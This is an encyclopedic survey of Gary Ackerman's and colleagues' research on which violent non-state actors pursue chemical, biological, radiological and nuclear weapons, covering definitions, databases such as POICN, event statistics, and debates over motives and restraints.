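# Gary Ackerman's research on which non-state actors seek chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and why

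## What Ackerman studies and the terms the research uses

Gary Ackerman is a terrorism researcher at the University at Albany, part of the State University of New York (SUNY). Since 2000 he has studied why some violent groups and individuals seek chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and whether they can succeed. These weapons cause harm with toxic chemicals, pathogens or toxins, radioactive material, or a nuclear explosion.

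Ackerman's research starts from the gap between talk about unconventional weapons and action to acquire or use them. Osama bin Laden called acquiring such weapons a religious duty in 1998, and in 2003 a Saudi cleric issued a ruling permitting their use against Americans. But Ackerman and Jacome (2018), in *WMD Terrorism*, found that only a minority of terrorists had ever pursued unconventional weapons and that fewer still had had even minimal success. They wrote that no non-state actor had unequivocally carried out an attack on the scale of a weapon of mass destruction (WMD). In the closest cases, there was doubt about what the perpetrators intended or how many people they harmed. Peter Bergen, a national security analyst who has not worked with Ackerman on these studies, reached a similar conclusion in CTC Sentinel (2026). He wrote that terrorists have managed only crude weapons of low lethality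 since the attacks of 11 September 2001, though he expects artificial intelligence and synthetic biology to widen their options.

Most violent groups may not want these weapons enough to pay for them, or they may want them but be unable to make them work. Ackerman's research tries to determine which explanation applies to each group. The answer affects how much governments should worry. Binder and Ackerman (2023), in *CBRN Terrorism*, argued that the potential for a "genuine WMD event" will persist and may grow, but that officials should keep their efforts in proportion to the threat and avoid exaggerating it.

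Ackerman grew up in South Africa, studied mathematics, law and international relations there, and took a master's degree at Yale in 2000. According to his CV on the University at Albany website, he then worked at the Monterey Institute of International Studies in California until May 2006, managing a database of criminal and terrorist incidents involving CBRN materials and directing a research programme on WMD terrorism. From June 2006 to December 2017 he worked at the National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START) at the University of Maryland, where he became founding director of its division for unconventional weapons and technology. In his 2014 doctoral thesis, he studied what leads terrorists to adopt new weapons technologies. He moved to Albany as an associate professor in January 2018. The university's staff page, *Gary Ackerman*, now lists him as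 a professor, and his SUNY research profile, also titled *Gary Ackerman*, includes an Albany project that runs to May 2027.

### Weapons, agents and actors

The term CBRN refers to types of weapon, while Ackerman uses WMD to refer to a level of effect. Ackerman and Jacome reserved WMD for CBRN weapons that would cause catastrophic casualties, widespread social disruption or devastating economic damage, beyond what all but the largest conventional attacks cause. Nuclear weapons always meet that standard, but whether chemical, biological or radiological weapons do depends on the amount and quality of the material and on the particular attack.

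The anthrax letters sent to US news organisations and senators in 2001 killed five people and left 17 gravely ill. The FBI held Bruce Ivins, a US Army researcher, solely responsible. The letters were a biological attack, but Bale and Ackerman declined to call them WMD in *Recommendations on the Development of Methodologies and Attributes for Assessing Terrorist Threats*, a report they researched at Monterey in 2004, because the sender had neither the intention nor the means to cause mass casualties. Their threshold was a substantial number of casualties, with 11 September as a rough benchmark. Under the wider 2018 definition, disruption alone can qualify, and the letters stopped mail service and closed a Senate office building. Excluding them under that definition is a matter of judgement, so the statement that no WMD attack has "unequivocally" occurred depends heavily on that qualifier.

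Other definitions are looser still. A provision of US criminal law counts conventional explosives as WMD, which would include an ordinary truck bomb. Ackerman wrote the Monterey report's passage on WMD and objected to such usage on practical grounds. If one label covers everything, analysts apply the odds of nuclear terrorism to crude chemical attacks. Nuclear terrorism is very unlikely and would be enormously destructive, while crude chemical attacks are much likelier and usually do little damage. The word "destruction" also draws attention away from fear. After the cult Aum Shinrikyo released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995, 5,510 people went to medical facilities, and more than 4,400 of them showed no symptoms of exposure. The Oklahoma City bombing of the same year killed 168 people and produced no such patients.

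A harm agent is the toxic chemical, organism, toxin or radioactive material itself. It becomes a weapon only when someone combines it with a means of delivery. A group that steals a radioactive source from a hospital has a harm agent but may have no way of exposing many people to it. The harm done by chemical, biological and radiological weapons depends almost entirely on how efficiently the attacker delivers the agent, so these weapons only sometimes reach the WMD level. States seldom face the problem in this form, because they usually develop the agent and delivery system together. Ackerman and Jacome pointed out that for a small group, delivery often adds technical obstacles and costs beyond those of the agent.

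News reports of foiled plots often blur the distinction between pursuing a CBRN weapon and having one. Bergen cites the 2025 arrest in Gujarat of a doctor with links to the Islamic State's Afghan affiliate, who was carrying raw material for the toxin ricin. This is good evidence of pursuit, meaning steps towards acquiring or using a CBRN weapon, but not that the doctor had a weapon or even a finished agent.

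*Anatomizing Chemical and Biological Non-State Adversaries* (Ackerman, Bale and colleagues, 2014), a START report with US defence funding, used the broad category of violent non-state actor, which covers any group or individual that uses violence without being a state. Jeffrey Bale, a historian of extremism who wrote the relevant part, defined terrorism more narrowly, as violence that involves not only a perpetrator and a victim but also a wider audience whose attitudes or behaviour the perpetrator wants to change. Under this definition, a massacre intended only to kill its victims is mass murder, not terrorism.

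Insurgents fight a government for territory or power, and they may want a toxic chemical for the same reason an army would. The Islamic State used chlorine and sulfur mustard in Syria for tactical purposes, according to Ackerman and Jacome. It was also a terrorist organisation, so the categories overlap, but it had far more resources than a clandestine cell. Bergen estimates that it had some 30,000 fighters and a population larger than New York City's to tax. A crime syndicate that poisons a rival is protecting its business and may not want publicity. Individuals may also have private motives, from jealousy to delusion. Bale noted that these individuals commit the overwhelming majority of each year's poisonings and deliberate infections. Most of them lack the knowledge or access for anything larger, but Ivins had both through his job.

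Ackerman, Bale and colleagues included all these actors because a government has reason to fear any of them. The drawback is that a count of "CBRN terrorism" can include events that are not terrorism in Bale's sense, and a finding about one kind of actor may not hold for another.

### Threat as motivation times capability

The 2014 team organised its analysis around what it called the standard threat equation:

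threat = motivation × capability

Multiplying the two factors reflects the fact that an actor needs both. Suppose an analyst scores each factor from 0 to 1, and an organisation has a capability of 0.9 but no interest in CBRN weapons. Adding the scores would give a high result of 0.9, but multiplying them gives zero. Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran supports, comes close to this case in Ackerman and Jacome's 2018 account. They judged it much better placed than any Sunni jihadist group to carry out a WMD attack, because of its money, networks and Iranian technical help, but they saw no motive at the time for it to use such a weapon against the West. A group that intensely wants a nuclear weapon but has no way to get one also scores low, because it lacks capability.

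Because threat is the product of motivation and capability, a change in one matters in proportion to the other. For example, a technology that makes a weapon easier to build adds little threat unless somebody wants the weapon.

None of this yields the probability of a successful attack, which is the chance that an actor attempts an attack multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. Nobody has measured either chance for most groups, and "motivation" has no natural unit. Bale and Ackerman used almost the same formula in the Monterey report and called it "far too simplistic to reflect the complexities of reality". In their account, motivation alone covers a group's ideology, its operational objectives and the psychology of its members, especially its leaders.

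Motivation and capability also affect each other. Motivation can produce capability, as in Bale and Ackerman's example of leaders who become fixed on a biological attack, postpone other operations and put everything into acquiring the means. Capability can also shape motivation, as when a group that happens to include several computer experts comes to favour cyberattacks because it has people who can carry them out. An analyst who scored the two factors separately and multiplied them would miss these effects.

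The formula is useful for setting an order of work. The 2014 team reviewed motivation first, then capability, and combined the two only at the end. This order guards against inferring that a group intends to use a weapon because it is able to or because it hates the target, a mistake Bale and Ackerman thought common in American threat assessments. The formula gives neither factor priority, but Bale went further in 2014 and called chemical and biological terrorism first of all a problem of demand, since the availability of dangerous materials would not matter if no violent group wanted them. By the same reasoning, wanting the materials would not matter if no group could use them. A better reason to study motives is that other researchers had neglected them.

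### Four methods for a rare event

In *WMD Terrorism Research*, Ackerman (2005) described the field as stuck at an "interpretive impasse". A survey of more than 120 books, articles and government reports had shown that the literature was increasingly repeating itself. This was partly because there were no WMD attacks to examine, so research remained speculative. Ackerman proposed, among other remedies, combining detailed studies of extremist groups more closely with quantitative work. In a 2009 chapter on gaps in the research, which Ackerman and colleagues quote in their 2014 report, he urged researchers to use "every analytical tool in the scientific toolbox" on existing data.

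The research starts with event databases, in which each entry describes one event, from a plot to a completed attack. Researchers use the entries to study who tried, with what kind of agent, how far they got and whether the pattern has changed over time. The 2014 team built a database of chemical and biological perpetrators. POICN (Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-state actors), which Markus Binder and Ackerman introduced in 2019, covers all four kinds of weapon. These databases can include only events that became public, so they miss undiscovered plots. They also leave out groups that never tried, so they cannot by themselves show how those groups differ from the ones that did.

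For that comparison, the 2014 START team used yearly data on more than 1,000 terrorist and insurgent organisations between 1998 and 2007. It fitted logistic regressions, models that estimate how far a trait such as size or ideology raises or lowers the chance of an outcome. The unit was the organisation-year, one organisation observed for one year. The rarity of CBRN cases limited this method the most. The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024) calls CBRN terrorism "extremely rare" within non-state terrorism as a whole, and in roughly 3,400 organisation-years the team had 15 uses or attempted uses of chemical weapons and one of a biological weapon. Even when it added plots, attempted purchases and possession without intent to use, the total was 60, or 1.75 per cent of organisation-years.

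The team also ran a regression designed for rare outcomes, which often gave much the same results, but this could not make up for missing cases. The main model of chemical weapons use had 15 explanatory variables, about one per event, while a common rule of thumb in statistics is to have around ten events per variable. The team acknowledged that it could not analyse biological weapons use because the data included only one case. Since the data describe organisations, the results are of little help in understanding someone like Ivins, who acted alone.

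Structured expert judgement can address events that have not happened yet, and can take account of new technologies and groups with no history of CBRN use. For the 2014 report, the START team held a workshop at which outside specialists brainstormed, played the part of adversaries, ranked possible perpetrators and estimated conditional probabilities (the chance of one step if an earlier step has occurred). The study looked ahead to 2022 and covered threats to the United States and its facilities abroad. Such estimates are still opinions, however carefully the organisers collect them, and Bale, reviewing the literature in the same report, described a field whose alarmists and sceptics had become entrenched.

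Case studies show how a group made decisions, found people with the right skills and dealt with failure, which the other methods leave out. Because serious CBRN programmes are so few, Ackerman looked for comparable efforts elsewhere. *Designing Danger* (Ackerman, 2016) introduced a set of studies of complex engineering by violent non-state actors, with systematic comparison across groups, technologies and periods. His own case was the mortar programme of the Provisional Irish Republican Army. Researchers can use it to study how an underground organisation learns to build difficult things, but not how the same organisation would cope with a pathogen or a nerve agent. They also cannot estimate how often such efforts succeed from a handful of chosen cases.

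Because each method has different weaknesses, the 2014 team used them together, drawing up a separate ranking of likely perpetrators from each strand of its work and then comparing the results. The strands were not fully independent, because the experts knew the same famous cases that fill the databases, and the databases supplied the outcomes for the regressions. Two rankings may therefore agree partly because both draw on the same few events.

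## Who has sought these weapons, and how often they attacked

Researchers at START began building POICN, the largest public record of these events, around 2010. According to START's *Violent Non-State Actor Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear (CBRN) Data Portal*, earlier datasets were too narrow, recorded too few details or treated every source as equally reliable. POICN's online successor is the CBRN Event Database, to which START adds new cases and new information about old ones. The latest totals come from Binder, who has continued the work since Ackerman moved to Albany.

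### From a plot to an attack

The database includes an event only if a person or group deliberately used, planned or threatened violence, operated outside a state's direct control, and had an ideological motive. Requiring an ideological motive excludes most poisonings, but START keeps some events that look criminal if the choice of target suggests that ideology played a part.

Ackerman and Pinson (2016), in *Speaking Truth to Sources*, put events on a seven-step scale: plot, attempted acquisition, possession of an agent, possession of a weapon, threat by someone who possesses a weapon, attempted use, and use. Even a very crude weapon counts. Ackerman, Binder and Iarocci (2014), in *A Global Picture of Non-State Actors and CBRN*, reduced the scale to plot or pursuit, possession, and attack. For the United States between 1990 and 2013, they counted 35 plots or failed attempts at acquisition,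 six cases of possession without an attack, and 47 attacks. The small number of cases that ended at possession suggests that people who got an agent usually went on to use it. It may also mean that the time between getting a simple agent and using it is short, which would leave the police little chance to step in.

A group's discussion of seeking or using an agent is enough to count as a plot, and START's *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database* also lists "proto-plots" among the contents. A general statement that such weapons are desirable, without a plan, does not count as an event. Nobody has a list of all the groups and individuals who have ever wanted a CBRN weapon, so the share of them who go on to attack is unknown. Researchers can calculate only the share of known events that became attacks.

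### How START grades doubtful reports

Many reports of CBRN plots are thin or exaggerated. None of the other conflict databases that Ackerman and Pinson examined published a full rating of its sources. POICN's coders therefore rate each source on its objectivity and competence, then grade the event by the number of independent sources that reported it. A source rated low on either measure does not count, two sources with the same bias are not independent, and several articles from one publisher count as one source. For example, if two newspapers from the same publisher and a partisan website rated low on objectivity all report a plot, the plot has one independent source.

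Coders use a separate rating for events whose nature remains unclear even when the reporting is good. In one case, all the sources reported that dozens of people died of a disease, but nobody could determine whether the outbreak was natural or deliberate. Coders also mark individual details, such as the date, when only one source gives them or when sources disagree.

Ackerman and Pinson applied this system to the first 449 events, from 1990 to 2010, using 3,290 sources. Only about half of the events (223) reached the highest grade. For 152 events, no second source confirmed the event type, meaning how far the perpetrators got. Sources contradicted each other on the event type for only 19.

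The results of an analysis can depend on which events it includes. When Ackerman and Pinson kept only the best-sourced events, the share in which the authorities caught a perpetrator changed by 13 percentage points. They also ran a regression on which step of the scale each event reached. With all 449 events, the coefficient for the Middle East and North Africa was 0.81, so the odds of reaching a higher step were about 2.2 times those in North America (e^0.81 ≈ 2.2). With only the 223 best-sourced events, the coefficient was 2.135, or about 8.5 times the odds. An analyst without the source grades could have obtained only the first result. Ackerman and Pinson ran these models to illustrate the method and warned against basing policy on them.

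### Half of known events became attacks

*Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced the finished database, with 517 events from 1990 to 2017. *Breaking taboos*, an article in the Journal of Peace Research, gives the number of uses among them as 224 (43 per cent). In January 2025, *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) reported 593 events from 1990 to 2024, of which 284 (48 per cent) were attacks.

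The increase from 224 to 284 does not mean that 60 attacks took place after 2017. Binder's figure includes attempted attacks, which the earlier count of uses may have left out, and START also searched back to 2000 for events it had missed. Such additions can raise a total considerably. The US total rose from 88 events in the 2014 count to 125 in Binder's, but the number of attacks rose only from 47 to 49. The rest of the net increase was in plots and other events that stopped short of an attack.

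The proportion that became attacks varies widely with ideology. Binder's table labels this proportion "success", but it includes failed attempts, so it measures how often people tried to use an agent, not whether the agent worked. The largest categories are as follows.

| Ideology | Events | Attacks, including attempts | Share of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islamist | 199 | 70 | 35% |
| Ethnonationalist | 126 | 56 | 44% |
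| Unknown | 60 | 45 | 75% |
| Cult | 44 | 27 | 61% |
| Possibly criminal | 43 | 12 | 28% |
| Left-wing | 41 | 28 | 68% |
| Right-wing | 22 | 2 | 9% |
| Anti-abortion | 22 | 22 | 100% |
| All events | 593 | 284 | 48% |

Some of these differences probably reflect how events come to light. An attack can be noticed even if nobody finds out who did it, whereas a plot usually becomes public because the police have caught someone. This would explain why events with an unknown ideology are so often attacks. The low right-wing figure could mean that these plotters are less capable or that the police stop them earlier. It is also based on only two attacks, so one more would raise the rate by half. The cult figure depends heavily on Aum Shinrikyo, so it is poor evidence about how another cult would behave.

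Binder found a chemical agent in 76.9 per cent of recorded events, a biological agent in 22.3 per cent and radioactive material in 9.6 per cent, while 3 per cent involved attempts to acquire nuclear material. The shares exceed 100 per cent in total because some plotters considered several types. Among attacks, the chemical share rises to 83.5 per cent and the biological share falls to 9.9 per cent, or 28 attacks. These percentages imply that roughly half of the events involving chemical agents became chemical attacks, compared with about a fifth for biological agents. About half of the biological events involved toxins, which are poisons made by living things and cannot spread from person to person. The database records no attack or attempted attack with a biological agent other than a toxin after 2011, and the last radiological one was in 2009.

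The 284 attacks killed at least 546 people through CBRN effects, or about two per attack, and injured at least 5,845. Binder could confirm deaths in only 65 attacks, an average of just over eight each, and injuries in 159. The true totals are probably higher, because public sources do not give the number of deaths for 28 attacks or the number of injuries for 38. The known deaths over 35 years are less than a fifth of those on 11 September 2001, the benchmark that Bale and Ackerman used for a WMD attack.

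Plotters used an agent or tried to use one in hundreds of known events, but almost none of them killed large numbers of people.

### A few campaigns account for the peaks

The number of events rose quickly in the early 1990s and has generally declined since about 2000. The last year with more than ten events of any kind was 2017. Binder traced the three main bursts of attacks to Aum Shinrikyo in Japan in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007, and its successor, the Islamic State, from 2014 to 2017. A smaller rise came in 2010, when nine of the 12 attacks took place in Afghanistan. All the attacks in the database since 2021 took place in Ukraine or Russia.

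The 1998 peak, one of the highest annual totals in the database, instead resulted from a single government's decision to publish. Chinese authorities reported 22 events that year and attributed all of them to one group. They reported only two other events from 1990 to 2024.

At least 122 of the 284 attacks, or 43 per cent, happened where and when an insurgency was active. Binder listed insurgencies in Afghanistan, Cambodia, Colombia, Iraq, Russia, Sri Lanka, Syria, Türkiye and Ukraine. He argued that researchers had for decades wrongly treated insurgent and terrorist use as one phenomenon, although insurgents often have more resources and a safer place to work. Excluding the insurgency attacks leaves at most 162, fewer than five a year worldwide. That smaller total is the better starting point for assessing the danger to a country at peace.

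Plots that ended before an attack followed a different pattern, increasing fairly steadily from 1990 to 2005, falling sharply, and then rising again from 2008 to 2012 and from 2015 to 2020. The last rise coincided with the Islamic State's expansion of operations abroad and included 36 plots that the plotters abandoned or the authorities stopped. It began and ended one to two years after the rise in the group's own attacks did. Binder thought the rises and falls matched periods of stronger enforcement, so a year with many foiled plots may reflect more police work as well as more plotting.

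### Individuals and autonomous cells

Formal groups were responsible for 64.4 per cent of the recorded ideologically motivated events, individuals for 14.2 per cent and autonomous cells for 7.8 per cent. The type of perpetrator is unknown in the rest. A 2014 article by Ackerman and Pinson examines individuals and cells, which together account for 22 per cent of these events.

Their share looks much larger in a second START database, which has one entry per person and includes criminals. Of its 541 people, 184 acted alone, 97 belonged to autonomous cells and 260 belonged to formal groups. But 136 of the 184 lone actors had criminal motives, while only 11 were Islamists and 12 were right-wing extremists. Nearly half of the database's 56 right-wing extremists acted alone or in a cell, compared with just under a third of its 168 Islamists.

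The deadliest lone actors were also criminals. Binder identified 12 people whose plots each killed at least five people, 203 in total. None had an ideological motive, and only one was known to have an advanced education. This is some evidence that a person can kill several people with a harm agent without much scientific training. It is not evidence about mass casualties, since these cases averaged about 17 deaths each. The database is also weak evidence about expertise in general, because START could not establish the education of 393 of the 541 people.

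The main database, which covers ideological events, leaves out purely criminal ones, and START has begun to collect those separately. The first version of the criminal database contains 71 events, mostly from 2014 to 2023, with at least 64 deaths and 3,180 injuries. Individuals carried out 87 per cent of the events. The main database has about eight times as many events but less than twice as many injuries. START included some outliers from earlier years because they were noteworthy, so the average may overstate the harm of a typical criminal event. Even so, a health service that counted only terrorism would underestimate how many poisoned patients to prepare for.

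### Plots that turned into something else

Perpetrators are known to have abandoned 32 CBRN plots, and in 12 of those cases they went on to plan a conventional attack. One British couple considered the toxin ricin in 2016 and then turned to a bomb. In Sydney in 2017, a cell directed by the Islamic State in Syria dropped a plan for a chemical attack, tried and failed to place a bomb on an aircraft, and returned to the chemical plan before the authorities stopped it.

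Binder suggested that many people who carried out conventional attacks may have looked into CBRN weapons first without anyone finding out. If so, the database misses many abandoned plots, and the true share of plots that become attacks is well below half. He also pointed out that making CBRN plots harder may push some plotters towards bombs, which they are more likely to get to work. A government might therefore prefer to leave a CBRN plot alone if it was confident that the plot was bound to fail and that it could keep watching.

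### What open sources miss

START uses only public material, mostly news reports, with some court and government documents. The United States accounts for 21 per cent of events and more than a third of the people in the actor database. Binder thought the openness of American courts was the most likely reason for the second figure. Fewer plots may become public in countries where the courts are closed or the press is weak.

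The share of events that became attacks varies between countries in a way that fits this explanation. In Iraq, 42 of 52 events were attacks, compared with 49 of 125 in the United States. During a war, there are few police or reporters to discover plots that never become attacks, though Iraqi insurgents may also have been better able to carry out their plans.

Some wartime reports are also false. Leitenberg (2018), in *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism*, cited a tally by the defence publisher Jane's of 76 chemical attacks by the Islamic State up to October 2017, 48 in Iraq and 28 in Syria. He warned that the figure might be substantially inflated, because the reports came from the Syrian government and the Islamic State, which both had reasons to exaggerate. Binder's database lists only 51 attacks in the two countries by all perpetrators over 35 years.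 Its count is probably lower partly because START's standards are stricter, but it may also omit real attacks that no independent source could confirm.

Ackerman and Pinson assumed that most errors in CBRN reporting come from sensationalism, which adds events that never happened. Analysts can reduce these errors by using their grades to drop the weakest cases. The grades cannot correct for events that nobody reported, a problem Ackerman and Pinson set aside.

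### Expert forecasts and the record

Some researchers have asked experts how likely a WMD attack is. Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015) did this for biological weapons in *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, a *Science* article that Ackerman co-wrote. The experts gave widely differing estimates of the chance of an attack within ten years. Boddie, Watson and colleagues argued that judging the security risks of biological research requires first estimating how likely these weapons are to threaten national security, and they called such assessments "fraught with uncertainty".

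The CBRN Event Database, which START's *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database Search* dates to December 2024, now covers most of that decade. It contains no biological attacks in those years except with toxins, which modestly favours the experts who gave low estimates. If one expert had put the chance of a non-toxin attack at 10 per cent and another at 60 per cent, they would have given a decade without one a 90 and a 40 per cent chance respectively, so the outcome would favour the first by a little over two to one. The database also excludes attacks by states and purely criminal attacks, so it cannot settle a forecast that included them.

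In 2008, a commission set up by the US Congress predicted that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. The paper *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat* noted that the commission's report arguably did not substantiate this forecast. In 2018, Ackerman and Jacome could still find no unequivocal case of such an attack.

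Leitenberg, a long-standing critic of official estimates of the biological threat, scorned expert surveys. He named Ackerman and the US senator Richard Lugar among those who had published the opinions of "supposedly 'informed' persons", but did not say which of Ackerman's surveys he meant. He linked such surveys to the alarm that followed the Tokyo attack and the anthrax letters, when prominent figures predicted mass casualties within five or ten years. He judged the current threat to be very low for all four types of weapon.

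*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* describes the answers to a survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophes as probably subjective and unreliable. The organisers had not allowed for the possibility that people with particular views were more likely to respond. They also had not calibrated the participants, which means checking whether events the participants give a 20 per cent chance happen about 20 per cent of the time. The paper still used the survey, alongside other models, because it was the only one of them that measured the probability in question directly.

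## Why some groups want these weapons and most do not

In his review of motives for the 2014 START report by Ackerman and colleagues, Jeffrey Bale writes that almost any reasonably professional terrorist group could carry out a small, crude chemical attack if it was determined to. If he is right, technical difficulty cannot explain why such attacks are rare, and most groups must lack a strong enough reason to attempt one. Technical difficulty may still explain why biological attacks are rare.

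Ackerman's chapter in the report supports this view. Of 126 well-documented perpetrators involved with chemical agents, 87 (69 per cent) went on to use one. The true share is probably lower, since many failed plots stay secret, but people who wanted to use a chemical agent still often managed to.

Bale described the choice of weapon as a series of filters. A group's ideology limits which weapons and how much harm its members can justify. The aims of a particular operation narrow the options, and the group's view of its own abilities narrows them again. Real groups skip steps or act on impulse, but the scheme distinguishes groups that reject CBRN weapons on principle from those that would accept them but conclude that a bomb would work better.

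### What groups want the weapons for

Binder and Ackerman sorted motives into three kinds: ideological or psychological, operational, and organisational. The most obvious operational motive is to kill large numbers of people. In 2004 the network of Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the jihadist leader in Iraq, came close to carrying out a mass-casualty chemical attack in Jordan, according to Harmouch (2025) in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*.

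Bale thought the wish to cause mass casualties led groups to CBRN weapons less often than people assume. A group that would be satisfied with dozens or hundreds of deaths can use explosives, as the bombers of Oklahoma City, Bali and Madrid did. The wish is a strong reason to seek CBRN weapons only for a group that wants to kill hundreds of thousands, and that group would need a nuclear weapon or a contagious pathogen, since chemical and radiological weapons could not kill that many even in ideal conditions.

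Bale thought the most important motive for terrorists in the strict sense was to cause fear. He expected an unconventional attack that killed dozens to frighten the public more than a bombing that killed hundreds, because people dread contamination and infection by things they cannot see. His examples were the Tokyo subway attack and the 2001 anthrax letters, which he thought the sender had apparently meant as warnings. Both were the first of their kind, so they are weak evidence that similar attacks would cause as much fear once people were used to them.

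Some groups have had narrower tactical aims. In 1984 the Rajneesh cult in Oregon infected 751 people with salmonella, hoping to keep nonmembers from voting in a local election. Ackerman and Jacome also listed covert delivery and making an area unusable for a long time as tactical reasons to use these weapons. The Islamic State's use of sulfur mustard against Kurdish fighters is the clearest battlefield case, though its commanders may have wanted to hurt and frighten the troops more than to keep them out of an area.

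A CBRN weapon might also raise a group's standing among its rivals, or a faction's standing within the group. Ackerman and Jacome described an Islamic State publication that claimed the group could acquire a nuclear weapon and smuggle it across the southern US border. They thought the group's recruiters and sympathisers were exploiting the propaganda value of such weapons. Because making such a claim takes almost no effort, the desire for status may better explain why groups talk about CBRN weapons than why they pursue them.

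A few people are drawn to the weapon itself, so even an effective bomb would be no substitute. Ackerman and Jacome described Aum Shinrikyo's leader, Shoko Asahara, as having an almost fetishistic liking for WMD, and wrote that two Americans, Denys Ray Hughes and Thomas Leahy, were fascinated by poisons of all kinds.

Groups may also want to possess an agent without using it. Bale listed deterrence, blackmail and selling the material for profit as motives. He thought Chechen separatists had acquired and displayed radioactive material mainly to put pressure on Russia. Far more groups could have such practical motives than a wish to destroy the world order.

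Many perpetrators have no political cause. Among the 215 identified perpetrators of chemical and biological events in Ackerman's chapter, criminal motives were the most common, followed by personal or religious ones. Among users and seekers of biological agents, personal motives were more common than criminal ones. Theories about terrorist ideology therefore explain little about many of the people involved.

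### What holds most groups back

Most violent groups claim to represent somebody, and they risk losing those people's support if they use a weapon those people find abhorrent. In July 2005 al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote to al-Zarqawi to criticise his brutality towards other Muslims, which was turning Iraqis against the organisation. Al-Zarqawi's successors still used chlorine in attacks in 2007. Bale wrote that those attacks had a tremendous psychological effect on the Iraqi public, which turned even more strongly against the jihadists.

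Groups that hold territory also have to consider retaliation. Bale argued that governments could deter Hezbollah and Hamas much as they deter states, because an enemy could occupy or destroy the land these groups control. Al-Qaeda had less to lose from such retaliation because it was spread across many countries. The Islamic State does not fit this argument well, since it governed a large territory and used chemical weapons anyway. It was already at war with most of its neighbours and a US-led coalition, so a chemical attack on Kurdish troops may have added little to the punishment it expected. Bale had allowed for a similar case, writing that this restraint could fail if a group believed its existence was under threat.

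Moral limits are harder to separate from calculation. Bale was puzzled that European left-wing groups of the 1970s and 1980s avoided chemical weapons, even though they hoped to provoke governments into repression and a chemical attack would have been a good way to do it. Either moral objections or concern for their supporters would explain this. Ackerman thought the radical environmentalists of the Earth Liberation Front were far less likely to choose chemical weapons than biological ones, because they regard chemicals as pollutants.

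For most groups, though, guns and bombs are enough. Their members already know how to use them, and explosives usually do more damage than a crude chemical or biological attack. Bale added that terrorists without scientific training share the public's dread of these agents. Someone willing to die instantly in a suicide bombing may not volunteer for a slow and painful death.

Bale warned in 2014 that these restraints might be gradually breaking down, as scientific knowledge spread and new groups cared less about public opinion. The record since then only partly supports his warning. The Islamic State's campaign began that year, but known events became rarer after 2017.

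### The dispute over religion

Bale argued that religious terrorists, and apocalyptic ones above all, were more likely than secular terrorists to use chemical or biological weapons in future. His reasoning had four steps:

1. Secular groups usually depend on outside sympathy and would lose much of it by using such a weapon.
2. Some religious groups answer only to their god or their own members, so they have less support to lose.
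3. People who are convinced that they are doing God's will can justify almost any act, which weakens the moral taboo.
4. Apocalyptic believers expect the corrupt world to end soon, most people to perish and a chosen few to enter an earthly paradise. If they think they must bring this about themselves, mass killing becomes part of their task.

The claim that religious groups have no outside audience is the weakest part of the argument, as Bale partly conceded. He wrote that most religious groups care at least somewhat about events in this world, and that many Islamist groups hope to win over other Muslims. In Algeria, some Islamist fighters were so appalled by the atrocities of their own organisation, the Armed Islamic Group, that they left and formed a rival.

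Whether apocalyptic belief leads a group to seek these weapons depends on what its members think they have to do. Some wait for the prophecy to come true, and others turn the violence on themselves, as the American group Heaven's Gate did. Even Aum Shinrikyo, the standard example, sometimes used its chemical agents for practical purposes such as killing critics and distracting the police. Bale concluded that religious extremism could help a group justify these weapons but did not automatically lead it to seek them.

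Other researchers rejected the emphasis on religion. In *Connections Can Be Toxic* (2012), Victor Asal, Ackerman and R. Karl Rethemeyer compared terrorist organisations and stressed organisational factors such as alliances. A group with many allies can get materials, skills and ideas from more people, whatever it believes. Bale listed the article among works that challenged the religious explanation, partly because most CBRN plots had come from non-religious groups and partly because religious and secular terrorists might be equally rational.

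He replied in a footnote that Islamist groups and some apocalyptic ones had shown a disproportionate interest in CBRN weapons, which "connectivity" could hardly explain. He also doubted that people who act on beliefs about supernatural beings are as rational as those with a materialist outlook, though he accepted that they can plan operations well. Ackerman was the lead author of the report containing this criticism and co-wrote the article it criticised, so neither position can simply be attributed to Ackerman.

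Both sides could be right about the numbers, so counting plots cannot settle the dispute. Suppose that 20 of 100 violent organisations are religious and 80 are secular, and that four of the religious groups and six of the secular ones pursue CBRN weapons. Most of the pursuers are secular, but a religious group is more than twice as likely to pursue the weapons (20 per cent against 7.5 per cent).

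Later data better support a narrower version of Bale's claim. Ackerman and Jacome attributed 31 per cent of events from 1990 to 2016 to religious extremists, but 71 per cent of those from 2012 onwards. The Islamic State accounted for much of that rise. In Ackerman's 2014 data, 28 of the 34 religiously motivated perpetrators were Sunni Islamists. These figures are evidence about jihadists in a particular period, but only weak evidence about religion in general.

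It also does not rule out the influence of alliances. The fighters who broke away in Algeria later allied with al-Qaeda, and many other jihadist groups have joined its network. If the groups with the strongest religious motives also have the most useful allies, researchers need many cases to tell the two influences apart, but they have only a few to study.

### Comparing groups that tried with groups that did not

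Asal, Nazli Avdan and Ackerman studied 140 insurgent groups from 1998 to 2012 in *Breaking taboos*, which appeared online in 2022. The 2012 article had concentrated on the structure and surroundings of organisations, and *Breaking taboos* also examined their behaviour over time. Its main finding was that groups that attacked cultural sites were more likely both to pursue CBRN weapons and to use them. The researchers interpreted such attacks as a sign that a group was willing to break accepted rules to shock people, and saw CBRN weapons as part of the same strategy of spreading fear.

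The interpretation fits Bale's view that fear is the central motive, but the finding has other possible explanations. A group may destroy a shrine because its doctrine condemns the shrine, without intending to shock anyone. Attacks on cultural sites would then partly indicate ideology. They might also indicate general brutality, or that a group has enough fighters to attack many kinds of target.

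The Islamic State's actions after the study period fit the finding. The group blew up ancient temples at Palmyra in Syria in 2015 and used chemical weapons around the same time. But this is only one more case, and it is not fully independent, because the group grew out of al-Qaeda in Iraq, which carried out chlorine attacks during the study period.

The small number of CBRN incidents limits this study, as it did START's 2014 regressions. The Global Terrorism Database records CBRN materials in only 433 of its 181,691 incidents from 1970 to 2017, or 0.24 per cent.

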